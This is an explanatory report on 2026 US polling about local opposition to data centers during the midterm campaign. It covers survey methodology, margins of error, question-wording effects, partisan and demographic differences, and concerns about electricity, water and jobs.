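# Polling on US opposition to data centers in the 2026 midterm campaign

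## What data centers are, and how polls and campaign groups work

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. Local opposition to new data centers had already been growing when plans to build them became an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections, both in Senate races and in local votes on what a town would allow. By late summer, pollsters were conducting national polls about data centers, and candidates and the AI industry were paying for ads about them.

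### The buildings and where companies put them

*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, describes a data center as a building that holds servers, storage devices and network equipment. Data centers existed before the AI boom, and photo storage, video streaming and online shopping depend on them. Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the equipment, and about 40% typically goes to cooling. Very large data centers are called hyperscale. The briefing sets the minimum at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, which is no bigger than a chain drugstore, but some hyperscale centers cover a million square feet or more.

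Power is a better guide to a data center's size than floor space. The average large project now in the pipeline would draw 62 megawatts and cost more than $2 billion, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in rural Louisiana, is one of the largest, with a planned capacity of 5,000 megawatts. Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, calculates that it could use as much electricity at a given moment as 870,000 to 3 million homes, depending on how one converts megawatts into homes.

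AI is the main reason for the building boom. Companies use data centers to train AI models and then to run them each time someone sends a query, a process called inference. Both jobs need specialized servers that draw more power than conventional ones. Axios reported in August that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were on course for more than $750 billion in capital spending in 2026, up 67% from the year before, with roughly three-quarters of it for AI. Data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that the share could reach 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

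Nobody has an exact count of data centers, partly because the term can cover anything from a few servers in a closet to a hyperscale campus. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) is an analysis of an industry database by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling and research organization. It reports more than 3,000 data centers in operation in February 2026 and more than 1,500 in development. Most existing centers (87%) are in urban areas, but most planned ones (67%) are in rural areas, and 39% of planned centers are in counties that currently have none. Three-quarters of the planned sites are in the South and the Midwest.

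Access to electricity explains at least part of the move. In the established locations, the wait for a grid connection may be too long for a project, and Lawson and colleagues cite analysts who expect building to shift to rural areas for that reason. The Pew percentages need careful reading because they count sites regardless of size, and "planned" includes land that a developer has bought but is only holding. Many of these projects may open late or never. One investment bank expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

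Data center siting became a local dispute because local governments make most of the decisions. Wiseman explains that they control whether and where a company may build through zoning, although West Virginia has taken that power away from them for certain large projects. People at a county hearing may worry about equipment noise, lights at night, exhaust from backup diesel generators, or the loss of farmland. According to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a New York policy research group, supporters point to economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base, while critics dispute those benefits and also cite the demand for energy and water. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* records another complaint, that companies disclose too little and the public has too small a role in the decision.

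If a utility builds new lines and power plants for a data center that does not pay for them directly, the cost can be passed on to all of the utility's customers. State regulators decide how to divide that cost. A household 100 miles away may therefore have a financial stake in a data center whose zoning it has no say in. This may help explain why concern extends beyond the neighbors. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and Seets and Radde found that people near an existing or planned one hold much the same views of its effects as everyone else.

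### How pollsters make a poll

A national poll estimates what all adults think from the answers of a thousand to a few thousand people. The best way to choose them is at random. A probability panel is a standing group of people whom a pollster has recruited at random, so that nearly every adult had a known chance of selection. Several of the 2026 surveys used AmeriSpeak, a probability panel run by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of the US household population and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and personal visits. For each survey, it draws a sample from the people who joined.

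Most of the people NORC approaches never answer. AP-NORC, the polling center that NORC runs with the Associated Press, surveyed 1,165 adults in late July. According to its *Survey Methodology* (2026), about 24.9% of the sampled households had joined the panel, and 29.7% of the panel members invited to this survey completed it. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%.

Pollsters usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. Suppose that adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample. The pollster counts each of their answers twice, and everyone else's at a little under nine-tenths, so that each group's share matches its share of the population. This makes the estimate more subject to chance, because it depends more on a small number of young respondents. AP-NORC weighted its July survey by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education,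 and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

An opt-in sample is drawn from volunteers who have signed up to take surveys online, often for small rewards. It is cheaper and faster, and the pollster weights it afterwards to resemble the population. But nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in it. If volunteers spend more time online than other people of the same age, education and politics, for instance, weighting on those traits will not remove the difference.

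Some pollsters combine random panels with opt-in panels. AP-NORC did so for a poll on the environmental effects of AI, which found wide concern about how data centers affect electricity prices and water supplies. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that NORC added respondents from opt-in online panels to its random panel and applied a calibration meant to account for the volunteers' bias. The hybrid sample of 3,424 adults is larger than the random panel alone would have given, but its accuracy depends on how well the calibration worked.

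A poll's publication date can also mislead, because it may come weeks after the field dates, the days on which the interviews took place. AP-NORC released the hybrid poll on September 16, nearly eight weeks after its last interviews on July 24. Between those dates, the governor of Texas froze new data centers and the governor of Pennsylvania imposed strict requirements on them. The results published in September could not reflect any effect those decisions had on public opinion.

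### Working out a margin of error

The margin of sampling error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample is expected to move a result, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and everyone selected answers, it depends only on the number of interviews and on the percentage in question. It is widest at 50%, and pollsters quote that value. For 3,424 adults the calculation is

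1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,424) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. Yet the margin that AP-NORC states for its hybrid poll, as Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports, is 2.2 points.

The gap comes from weighting and a more complicated sample. Statisticians express it as a design effect, the factor by which the poll's actual design increases variance compared with a simple random sample. Because variance is the square of the error, the design effect here is (2.2 / 1.67)², or about 1.7. Dividing 3,424 by 1.7 gives an effective sample of about 2,000, meaning the poll has about as much chance error as 2,000 perfectly random interviews. The smaller July survey's stated margin of 3.7 points also implies a design effect of about 1.7, with an effective sample of about 700.

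The margin of error is larger for subgroups than for the full sample. In its July survey, AP-NORC reported margins of 5.4 points for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents, so a five-point difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. The margin is also larger, often nearly double, for the gap between two answers to the same question, such as the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed.

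The margin of error covers only chance in drawing the sample. It does not cover the effects of wording, though a question that mentions higher bills may draw different answers from one that mentions new jobs. It also does not cover nonresponse. If the 7% or so who answer care more about public affairs than the 93% who do not, weighting by age and past vote may not remove the difference. Opt-in samples have a deeper problem, because the formula assumes random selection and the volunteers selected themselves. For a hybrid sample, the stated margin is only as good as the calibration behind it. More interviews would shrink the margin without fixing any of these problems. Two polls that differ by six or seven points may both have sampled properly but asked different questions of different kinds of respondents.

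### Who may pay for campaign advertising

Three kinds of organization paid for most of the advertising relevant here, and federal law requires different disclosures from each. A candidate committee is the candidate's own campaign organization. It may accept only limited sums from each donor and nothing directly from corporations, and it must publicly report what it receives and spends. On June 30, during the campaign, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties spend in coordination with their candidates. The limits on contributions to candidates and the disclosure rules remain in place, according to *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these laws.

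A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It may accept money from corporations and labor unions. It mainly funds independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026) defines as communications that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat and that no candidate has helped to plan. A super PAC must report its donors and must register once it has raised or spent more than $1,000 in a year on federal elections. Similar rules typically apply in state and local races, according to *Forming and Operating Super PACs* (2025), a guide for consultants from the law firm Covington.

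A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit advocacy organization that may run political ads and generally need not disclose its donors, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name, while the people or companies behind the nonprofit can remain undisclosed.

Issue ads promote a policy or an industry without urging people to vote for or against a candidate. A commercial that praises data centers and mentions no politician is not an independent expenditure, so its sponsor need not report it to the FEC as one. Public totals of election spending can therefore leave out such campaigns entirely.

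The FEC could not penalize anyone for a late or incomplete filing during the campaign because it lacked a quorum of four commissioners. It had been without one since May 1, 2025. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that by early December 2026 the agency had only two commissioners and a backlog of more than 300 cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FEC cannot enforce the law or issue rules without a quorum, but the law stays in effect and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The agency kept publishing disclosure reports, and these filings are still the best record of who paid for what.

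### What was on the ballot on November 3

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's term, in this case Donald Trump's second. All 435 House seats and 35 of the 100 Senate seats were up for election, and Republicans held 22 of those Senate seats, according to Stony Brook University's *Why Midterms Matter*. Republicans had the majority in both chambers. Companies were building or planning data centers in most of the competitive House districts, according to Axios.

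Voters in 36 states also chose a governor. Michigan Public's *Here's a look at the 36 races for governor this year* (2026) reported in May that Republicans held 26 of the 50 governorships and Democrats 24. These offices arguably matter more for data centers than seats in Congress do, because states regulate electricity rates and set the limits of local zoning.

Voters weighed in on data centers most directly through local ballot measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 of these measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Some proposed a complete ban and others a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to permits or construction. Some questions in Illinois were only advisory. Measures in four Ohio towns (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury) proposed banning any data center that uses more than 25 megawatts, which would allow small facilities but rule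 out the average large project now in development.

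## How many Americans opposed local data centers, and how fast that changed

In the summer of 2026, most national polls found that a majority of Americans opposed a new data center in their area. Opposition ranged from 58% to 75% in five polls published in August and September, though it was lower in a few others. Pollsters who had asked the same question before found that opposition had grown quickly, in several cases by more than 20 points within a year.

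### What the polls found

The highest figure came from Heatmap Pro, a data service of the climate news site Heatmap. In its August poll, 75% of registered voters opposed AI data centers in their area and 61% strongly opposed them, according to Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026). Embold Research conducted the poll by texting people a link to an online questionnaire. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

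On September 6, NBC News released a larger SurveyMonkey poll of more than 7,000 adults. Of those surveyed, 69% opposed local AI data centers, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reports that 45% were strongly opposed and 9% strongly in favor. Opposition was a little lower, at nearly two-thirds, in a YouGov poll conducted for the Economist from August 28 to 31, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). In the same poll, 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good for it.

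*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports the most fully documented poll. The research company SSRS surveyed 1,320 adult citizens for the center between June 16 and July 19. In that survey, 61% opposed new data centers in their area (44% strongly), 14% favored them, and 25% neither supported nor opposed them. Opposition had been 49% in an earlier round in February and March, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also gives the exact question.

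In results published on September 17, the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 58% of respondents would oppose a data center in their local community, up from 32% in December. Strong opposition rose from 17% to 36% (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). Pew reported on September 22 that a majority would be uncomfortable with a data center nearby. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) dates that shift to the period since January and reports that many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. A CNN poll by SSRS, published a week after Navigator's, found mostly negative feelings about data center construction and no sharp divide between the parties, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026).

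Some polls found less opposition. Volcovici and Lange report that in a June Ipsos poll for Reuters, 57% said they would oppose a data center in their community and 14% were fine with one. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* puts opposition among likely voters at 52% and support at 39%. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, reported even lower opposition in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). In that survey, by the pollster Public First, 46% opposed data centers in their communities and 26% supported them. Data centers still had the least support of ten kinds of local development, while 58% supported new housing.

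Only one of these polls found more people in favor than against. In a May RMG Research poll of 1,000 registered voters, 49% favored a data center in their community and 40% opposed it. The question, which Napolitan News Service (2026) published in full, first described data centers as the source of the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth and streaming, and it did not mention AI or electricity. The result is therefore a poor guide to what people think without such an introduction.

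The table below also includes an April survey, part of a longer series, from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Text in quotation marks is the pollster's exact wording. All dates are in 2026.

| Pollster and sponsor | Interviews | Published | Sample | Question | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–Mar. 20 | May 7 | 1,330 adults, probability panel | "the construction of new data centers in your area" | 21% | 49% | 31% |
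| Change Research | Apr. 3–7 | – | 2,702 registered voters, online | Data centers in the local area | 25–26% | 65% | – |
| RMG Research for Napolitan News Service | May 5–6 | – | 1,000 registered voters | "a new data center being built in your community", after a favorable description | 49% | 40% | 22% |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Six days in June | June | 4,531 people | A data center in the community | 14% | 57% | – |
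| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Aug. 10 | 1,320 adult citizens, probability panel | Same as in the spring | 14% | 61% | 44% |
| Rasmussen Reports | June 21–23 | July 2 | 1,129 likely voters | "a proposal to build a data center in your community" | 39% | 52% | 35% |
| Embold Research for Heatmap Pro | Aug. 8–13 | Aug. 20 | 2,045 registered voters, by text message | AI data centers in the area | – | 75% | 61% |
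| Public First with ITIF | – | Aug. 26 | General public | Data centers in the community | 26% | 46% | – |
| YouGov for the Economist | Aug. 28–31 | – | General public | A data center in the community | – | Nearly two-thirds | – |
| SurveyMonkey for NBC News | – | Sept. 6 | More than 7,000 adults | Data centers in the area | – | 69% | 45% |
| Navigator Research | – | Sept. 17 | General public | A data center in the local community | – | 58% | 36% |

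### Why the totals differ

The answer choices that pollsters offer probably explain more of the spread between polls than anything else. Gallup found 71% opposed in interviews from March 2 to 18 (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*), while Annenberg found 49% in the same weeks. The 22-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and a change in public opinion can't explain it because the polls overlapped.

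Gallup's question listed four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Annenberg's respondents could also say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and 30% did. Leaving out everyone who took no side gives the following shares against:

Annenberg: 49 / (49 + 21) = 70%

Gallup: 71 / (71 + 27) = 72%

The two polls had nearly the same results among people who took a side. They differed in how many people did, because that number depends on whether the pollster offers a neutral option.

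The same reasoning helps explain the gap between the summer polls. If a little over half of the 25% who chose "neither" in Annenberg's second round had opposed data centers when pressed, Annenberg would have found 75% opposed, the same as Heatmap. Heatmap did count some people as unsure, but a person with mixed feelings may find it easier to choose "neither" than to say "I don't know". Timing also explains part of the gap, because Heatmap's interviews took place more than five weeks later on average, while opposition was still growing.

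NBC's poll may not have offered a neutral answer. KYMA reports that 36% of the poll's respondents approved of President Trump's job performance and 64% disapproved, which adds up to 100%. The figures for his handling of the war with Iran also add up to 100%. If the data center question had the same form, the 31% who did not oppose a data center must have supported one. Support would then be more than twice the 14% in Annenberg's poll, while opposition would be only eight points higher than in Annenberg's.

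At the low end, Public First's poll with ITIF found 46% opposed to data centers, but 28% of respondents neither supported nor opposed them. Among those who took a side, 64% were opposed, which is much closer to the other polls. Offering a neutral answer does not always lower opposition that much. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed about 3,200 adults, included "No Opinion" among the answers, and still found 65% opposed.

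Change Research asked registered voters three times about building data centers across the country, in their local area, and on property near their own homes. The answers became more negative at each step closer to home.

| Where the data centers would be | March 2025: support / oppose | December 2025: support / oppose | April 2026: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
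| In the local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| On property near the respondent's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

In April, the same voters opposed data centers near their homes by eight or nine points more than data centers in their area. News reports often blur the two. NationofChange's headline about the Heatmap poll refers to a data center near people's homes, while Common Dreams describes the question as one about people's area. In covering the NBC poll, TechRadar refers to facilities near people's homes, while KYMA refers to data centers in their area. Readers who compare polls using such reports could mistake a difference in the question for a difference in opinion.

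Whether a pollster surveys all adults or only voters seems to matter less. The highest opposition in the table (Heatmap's 75%) and the lowest (RMG's 40%) both came from polls of registered voters, and one of the lower figures came from Rasmussen's poll of likely voters. Voters may well differ from other adults on this issue, but any difference is too small to separate from the other differences between these polls.

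The effect of sample type is harder to judge. Annenberg used a probability panel, while Change Research surveyed people online and weighted the results by age, gender, race, education and 2024 vote. Change Research gives a margin of error of 2.0 points for its April survey, compared with Annenberg's 3.5. The smaller margin reflects a sample twice as large and lighter weighting (an implied design effect of about 1.1, against 1.7), but it does not cover errors from how people came to be in the sample. Embold Research, which conducted the Heatmap polls, is an arm of Change Research. If the company's samples contain too many opponents, both sets of figures will be too high, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated firms.

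### How fast opposition grew

The Change Research surveys go back furthest, to March 2025, when 51% of voters supported local data centers and 26% opposed them. Nine months later, 36% supported them and 52% opposed them. By April 2026, support had fallen to about a quarter of voters and opposition had risen to 65%. The April survey asked the question both with and without a mention of AI, and the results for local data centers were almost the same.

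Heatmap's poll is the best measure of how fast opposition grew, because it asked the same question in the same words four times. NationofChange reports that opposition was 42% in August 2025, 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August. The fastest rise was about 19 points between February and May, compared with 9 points in the previous six months and about 5 in the following three. It came well before most of the campaign advertising.

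Other pollsters found a similar pace over different periods. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that voters' opposition to data centers went from 42% in December to 63% in July, while support slipped from 33% to 27%. The rises, and the approximate time each took, are:

- Change Research: 39 points in 13 months
- Heatmap: 33 points in 12 months
- Navigator: 26 points in nine months
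- Emerson: 21 points in seven months
- Annenberg: 12 points in four months

Each of these works out to about three points a month, even though the questions, samples and starting dates were all different. That makes it unlikely that the rise came from a quirk in any one firm's method. Heatmap's repeated polls show, however, that the change was very uneven within the year.

The same pollsters agree much less about the level of opposition. In December 2025, Navigator had it at 32%, Emerson at 42% and Change Research at 52%. The Navigator figure comes from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), published on December 16. Trends are only meaningful within a single pollster's series. Comparing Change Research's December figure with Navigator's September figure would show a rise of 6 points, while comparing Navigator's December figure with Heatmap's August figure would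 show a rise of 43 points.

Later polls suggest that opposition grew more slowly. An earlier Economist/YouGov poll found 60% opposed to a data center in their community, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, so the late-August figure was perhaps five points higher. Rasmussen's figure also rose five points, from 52% in June to 57% in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23. Each Rasmussen poll had a three-point margin of error, so chance could account for about four points of that increase.

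Adam Carlson, a founding partner of the polling firm Zenith Polls, wrote that he did not think he had ever seen opinion on an issue shift so quickly, Common Dreams reports. One reason may be that many people had no settled view. Change Research found that most voters in early 2025 had heard little or nothing about data centers in their local communities. By August 2025, about two-thirds had heard at least "some" about data centers. People tend to hold their first answers to an unfamiliar question loosely, so a year of news about large projects could change those answers more easily than it could change views on abortion.

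Unfamiliarity can only be part of the explanation, because support also fell. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share of Change Research's respondents who took no side on local data centers fell from 23% to about 10%, and support fell by about 25 points. In net terms, the loss of supporters accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise in opposition. These totals can't show whether supporters became opponents directly, because some supporters may have become unsure while unsure people became opponents. Only repeated interviews with the same people could distinguish the two. Justin Slaughter, an executive at the investment firm Paradigm, nevertheless read the Heatmap results as proof that opponents were converting supporters directly.

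### Whether Annenberg's rise exceeds sampling error

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's polls show the smallest rise in the list, from 49% to 61%, but their samples are the best documented, which makes them a good test of whether chance could explain the rise. The test uses the standard error of each result, which is the typical size of the chance error. For a weighted sample, the standard error formula includes the design effect. The center reports a design effect of 1.68 for the spring poll, and its stated margin of error of 3.5 points for the summer poll implies the same value.

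Spring: √(1.68 × 0.49 × 0.51 / 1,330) ≈ 0.0178

Summer: √(1.68 × 0.61 × 0.39 / 1,320) ≈ 0.0174

The errors of two separate samples combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.0178² + 0.0174²) ≈ 0.0249

The 95% margin of error for the difference between the rounds is about 4.9 points. The 12-point rise is well over twice that, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. The true rise was probably between 7 and 17 points.

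That formula assumes that the two rounds questioned entirely different people. Some people may have answered both, since Annenberg reports whether people's use of AI at the start predicted their later view of data centers, which requires answers from the same people in both rounds. An overlap would normally make the margin smaller. Using the same question and the same kind of panel twice also removes much of the error that a margin does not cover. For example, if the panel leans toward opponents, it probably did so in both March and July.

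The growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while moderate opposition slipped from 18% to 16%. Over the same months, views of AI itself hardly changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were much more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, yet 60% of them opposed local data centers, compared with 64% of nonusers. The change over those four months therefore seems to have had more to do with data centers than with AI. Boudreau found that views of AI also worsened over a longer period, with net favorability (favorable minus unfavorable views) falling from +8 in December to −9 in September.

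### Differences by party

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose local data centers in every poll that compared them. About half of Republicans were opposed in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% in Navigator's, 54% in Annenberg's summer round, and 53% to 55% in Change Research's April survey. Estimates for Democrats varied more, with 63% opposed in Navigator's poll, 69% in Annenberg's, and 73% to 76% in Change Research's. The gap between the parties was 10 points in Navigator's poll and about 20 in Change Research's.

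Heatmap published its party results as net support (the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed), which was −43 for Republicans, −65 for independents and −75 for Democrats. Net figures look dramatic because each percentage point that switches from support to opposition lowers them by two points. If 10% of Republicans were unsure, −43 would mean that about 67% opposed data centers and 23% supported them. Opposition of 67% would still be well above the other estimates for Republicans.

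Independents were closer to Democrats in Heatmap's poll and closer to Republicans in the other two, with 56% opposed in Navigator's and 53% in Annenberg's. Small samples may explain some of this difference. Annenberg's spring round included only 115 independents, so the margin of error for that group is about 12 points.

Pollsters disagree about whether the partisan gap was growing. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that a July Politico poll found attitudes had become more negative and more polarized over six months. Animosity had grown faster among Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In the poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed data centers within three miles of their homes, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Those figures are low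 for sites so close to home. Public First conducted both this poll and the ITIF one, so its questions or samples may produce less opposition than other firms find.

In Annenberg's two rounds, by contrast, the gap between the parties shrank, if anything, from 19 points to 15. Between the spring and the summer, Republican opposition rose by 16 points, from 38% to 54%, and Democratic opposition rose by 12, from 57% to 69%. Chance could easily account for that narrowing, because the margin of error for a change in the gap is about 10 points if the summer sample had about as many Democrats and Republicans as the spring one. The rise among Republicans is much larger than its margin of error of about 8 points, so they clearly became more opposed.

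### Differences by age, education and place

The polls conflict on how opposition varies by age. Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30 (70%) and the least among those 65 and older (57%). Boudreau lists people aged 55 and up among the groups most opposed, at 63%, compared with 58% of everyone in Navigator's poll. The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reports that six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania, polled from August 17 to 21, opposed building AI data centers, as did eight in ten of the youngest. That is consistent with Annenberg's finding about young adults, but the question was about data centers in the United States generally, and the poll covered only one state.

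The age groups are too small to settle how opposition varied by age. If Annenberg had about 250 people in each of its youngest and oldest groups, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 11 points. The 13-point gap it found would then probably be real, but it is only slightly larger than that margin. It is safer to conclude that majorities of both young and old people were opposed. The University of Virginia's project also found that opposition was common across generations.

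Emerson's July poll found the largest difference between any two groups, with 79% of voters with a postgraduate degree opposing data centers, compared with 37% of those with a high school degree. Since December, opposition had risen by 27 points in the first group and 9 points in the second. These uneven increases are hard to reconcile with the claim by Common Dreams that support collapsed uniformly across all demographics. Emerson's results also seem inconsistent with Navigator's, in which people earning less than $50,000 a year were slightly more opposed than average (60%). Income and education usually rise together, so one would expect the two polls to show differences in the same direction.

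Rural opinion matters particularly here because two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas. In Heatmap's poll, net support among rural voters was −63, 20 points lower than among Republicans, even though TechRadar notes that rural voters have trended Republican in recent years. Living where a data center might be built seems to matter more to these voters than their party leaders' views, although Heatmap didn't ask for their reasons. In Navigator's question about general opinion of data centers, 62% of rural residents had an unfavorable view, compared with 58% nationwide. Navigator also found 62% local opposition in the Midwest. These differences are small and don't suggest that opposition is mainly rural or urban.

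### How high the issue ranked

A person can oppose a data center without caring much about it when choosing a candidate. When Navigator asked which issues the president and Congress should prioritize, 16% named AI, up from 7% in December but far behind inflation and the cost of living (60%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (38%). Respondents could evidently pick several issues, since the shares add up to more than 100%.

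The question probably understates the political importance of data centers, because it was about AI as a whole. Someone who opposes a data center for fear of a higher electricity bill could reasonably have chosen the cost of living instead. In the same poll, the most common concern about data centers was energy use and its effect on utility costs. Still, 36% strongly opposed a data center in their community, more than twice the share who named AI as a priority, so many strong opponents must have ranked other issues higher.

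Candidates could easily get a different impression from the people they meet. NationofChange reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said data centers and AI came up in every conversation and at every stop. But people who talk to candidates care more about politics than most, and Michigan had a dispute over a $7 billion data center on farmland in Saline. In local government, a determined minority may be enough to stop a project. By August, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers.

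### Polls from before the industry's campaign

On August 31 the AI industry announced an advertising campaign to defend data centers. Several polls published in September include few or no interviews from after that date. AP-NORC's September poll on AI and the environment used interviews from July. The Economist/YouGov poll ended on the day of the announcement. NBC News released its results six days later, so it had little time to interview people who had seen the new ads. The Heatmap and Annenberg polls, which journalists continued to cite, had ended by mid-August.

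Navigator labels its poll as a September survey, so its interviews probably came after the announcement. Its 58% is the lowest of the five main totals, but the industry's ads may not be the reason. Navigator was also the lowest of the three pollsters in December, 10 points below Emerson and 20 below Change Research, when no such campaign existed. A better test would compare later polls with earlier ones by the same firm, or at least use interviews from well into the fall. The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), published on October 21, was one of the first that could have picked up an effect.

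## What people told pollsters about electricity, water and jobs

Pollsters in 2026 also asked how people expected data centers to affect nearby communities. Higher electricity costs were the leading worry in most polls that offered a list of concerns, and water usually came second. Jobs were the most appealing benefit, but by August Americans were about as likely to think data centers were bad for local jobs as good for them.

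### How views changed between January and August

Pew's two surveys are the best record of how these beliefs changed, because both asked about the same five effects. Pew surveyed 8,512 adults from January 20 to 26 and 10,548 from July 20 to August 9. For each effect, people could call data centers mostly good, mostly bad or neither, or say they were not sure. The January figures below come from *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), and the August figures from *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy and Pogorelec, 2026).

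| Effect on | Mostly bad, Jan. | Mostly bad, Aug. | Mostly good, Jan. | Mostly good, Aug. | Neither, Jan. | Not sure, Jan. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 4% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 6% | 4% | 10% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 6% | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 25% | 21–24% | 17% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 23% | 21–24% | 12% | 27% |

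The Pew Research Center (2026) put its five January questions only to adults who had heard at least a little about data centers, but reported the answers as shares of all adults. The answers add up to only about 75% because the other quarter had heard nothing about data centers. Among those asked, 53% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, or 39% of all adults.

This matters for the trend, because by August only 12% of adults had not heard of data centers. If Pew used the same filter again, negative answers would have become more common even if nobody had changed their mind. For the environment, the share would have risen from 39% to

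0.88 × 53% ≈ 47%.

The actual figure was 54%, so wider awareness alone could account for about 8 of the 15 points. The same calculation gives about 6 of the 12 points for home energy costs, but only 5 of the 19 for quality of life near a data center. Opinion itself therefore seems to have shifted most on quality of life. Chance is unlikely to explain any of the five increases, since the January margin of error was 1.4 points.

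The share of rural residents who thought data centers were bad for the environment rose 18 points between January and August, from 32% to 50%, compared with a 15-point rise among all adults. Six in ten people also told Pew in August that they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area.

### Electricity bills

AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) asked adults in a hybrid poll in July how concerned they were about data centers' effects on the places where companies build them. According to EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026), 63% were extremely or very concerned about electricity prices, and 84% were at least somewhat concerned. Fewer were concerned about power outages, with 53% extremely or very concerned and 78% at least somewhat concerned.

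Navigator gave respondents a list of concerns about data centers in its September poll. The most common choice, at 44%, was that data centers would use too much energy and raise utility costs, Boudreau reports. Russell and colleagues found that the same concern had led in December, in both parties and across racial groups.

In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents were concerned that "the electricity required to use AI could make electricity more expensive" (Ipsos, 2026). This is the highest figure among probability-panel polls in which people rated electricity on its own. The statement mentions AI but not data centers, so people could agree with it without having any view on a data center nearby. Mark Thompkins, a 65-year-old Republican respondent from rural Indiana, told Reuters (2026) that he found the prospect "extremely concerning" because his bills were already high.

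In a Pew survey published in May, 43% of Americans considered data centers a "major reason" for rising power bills, according to The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026). That is well below the shares who expressed concern in the Ipsos and AP-NORC polls, but concern about a future increase is different from blaming data centers for current bills.

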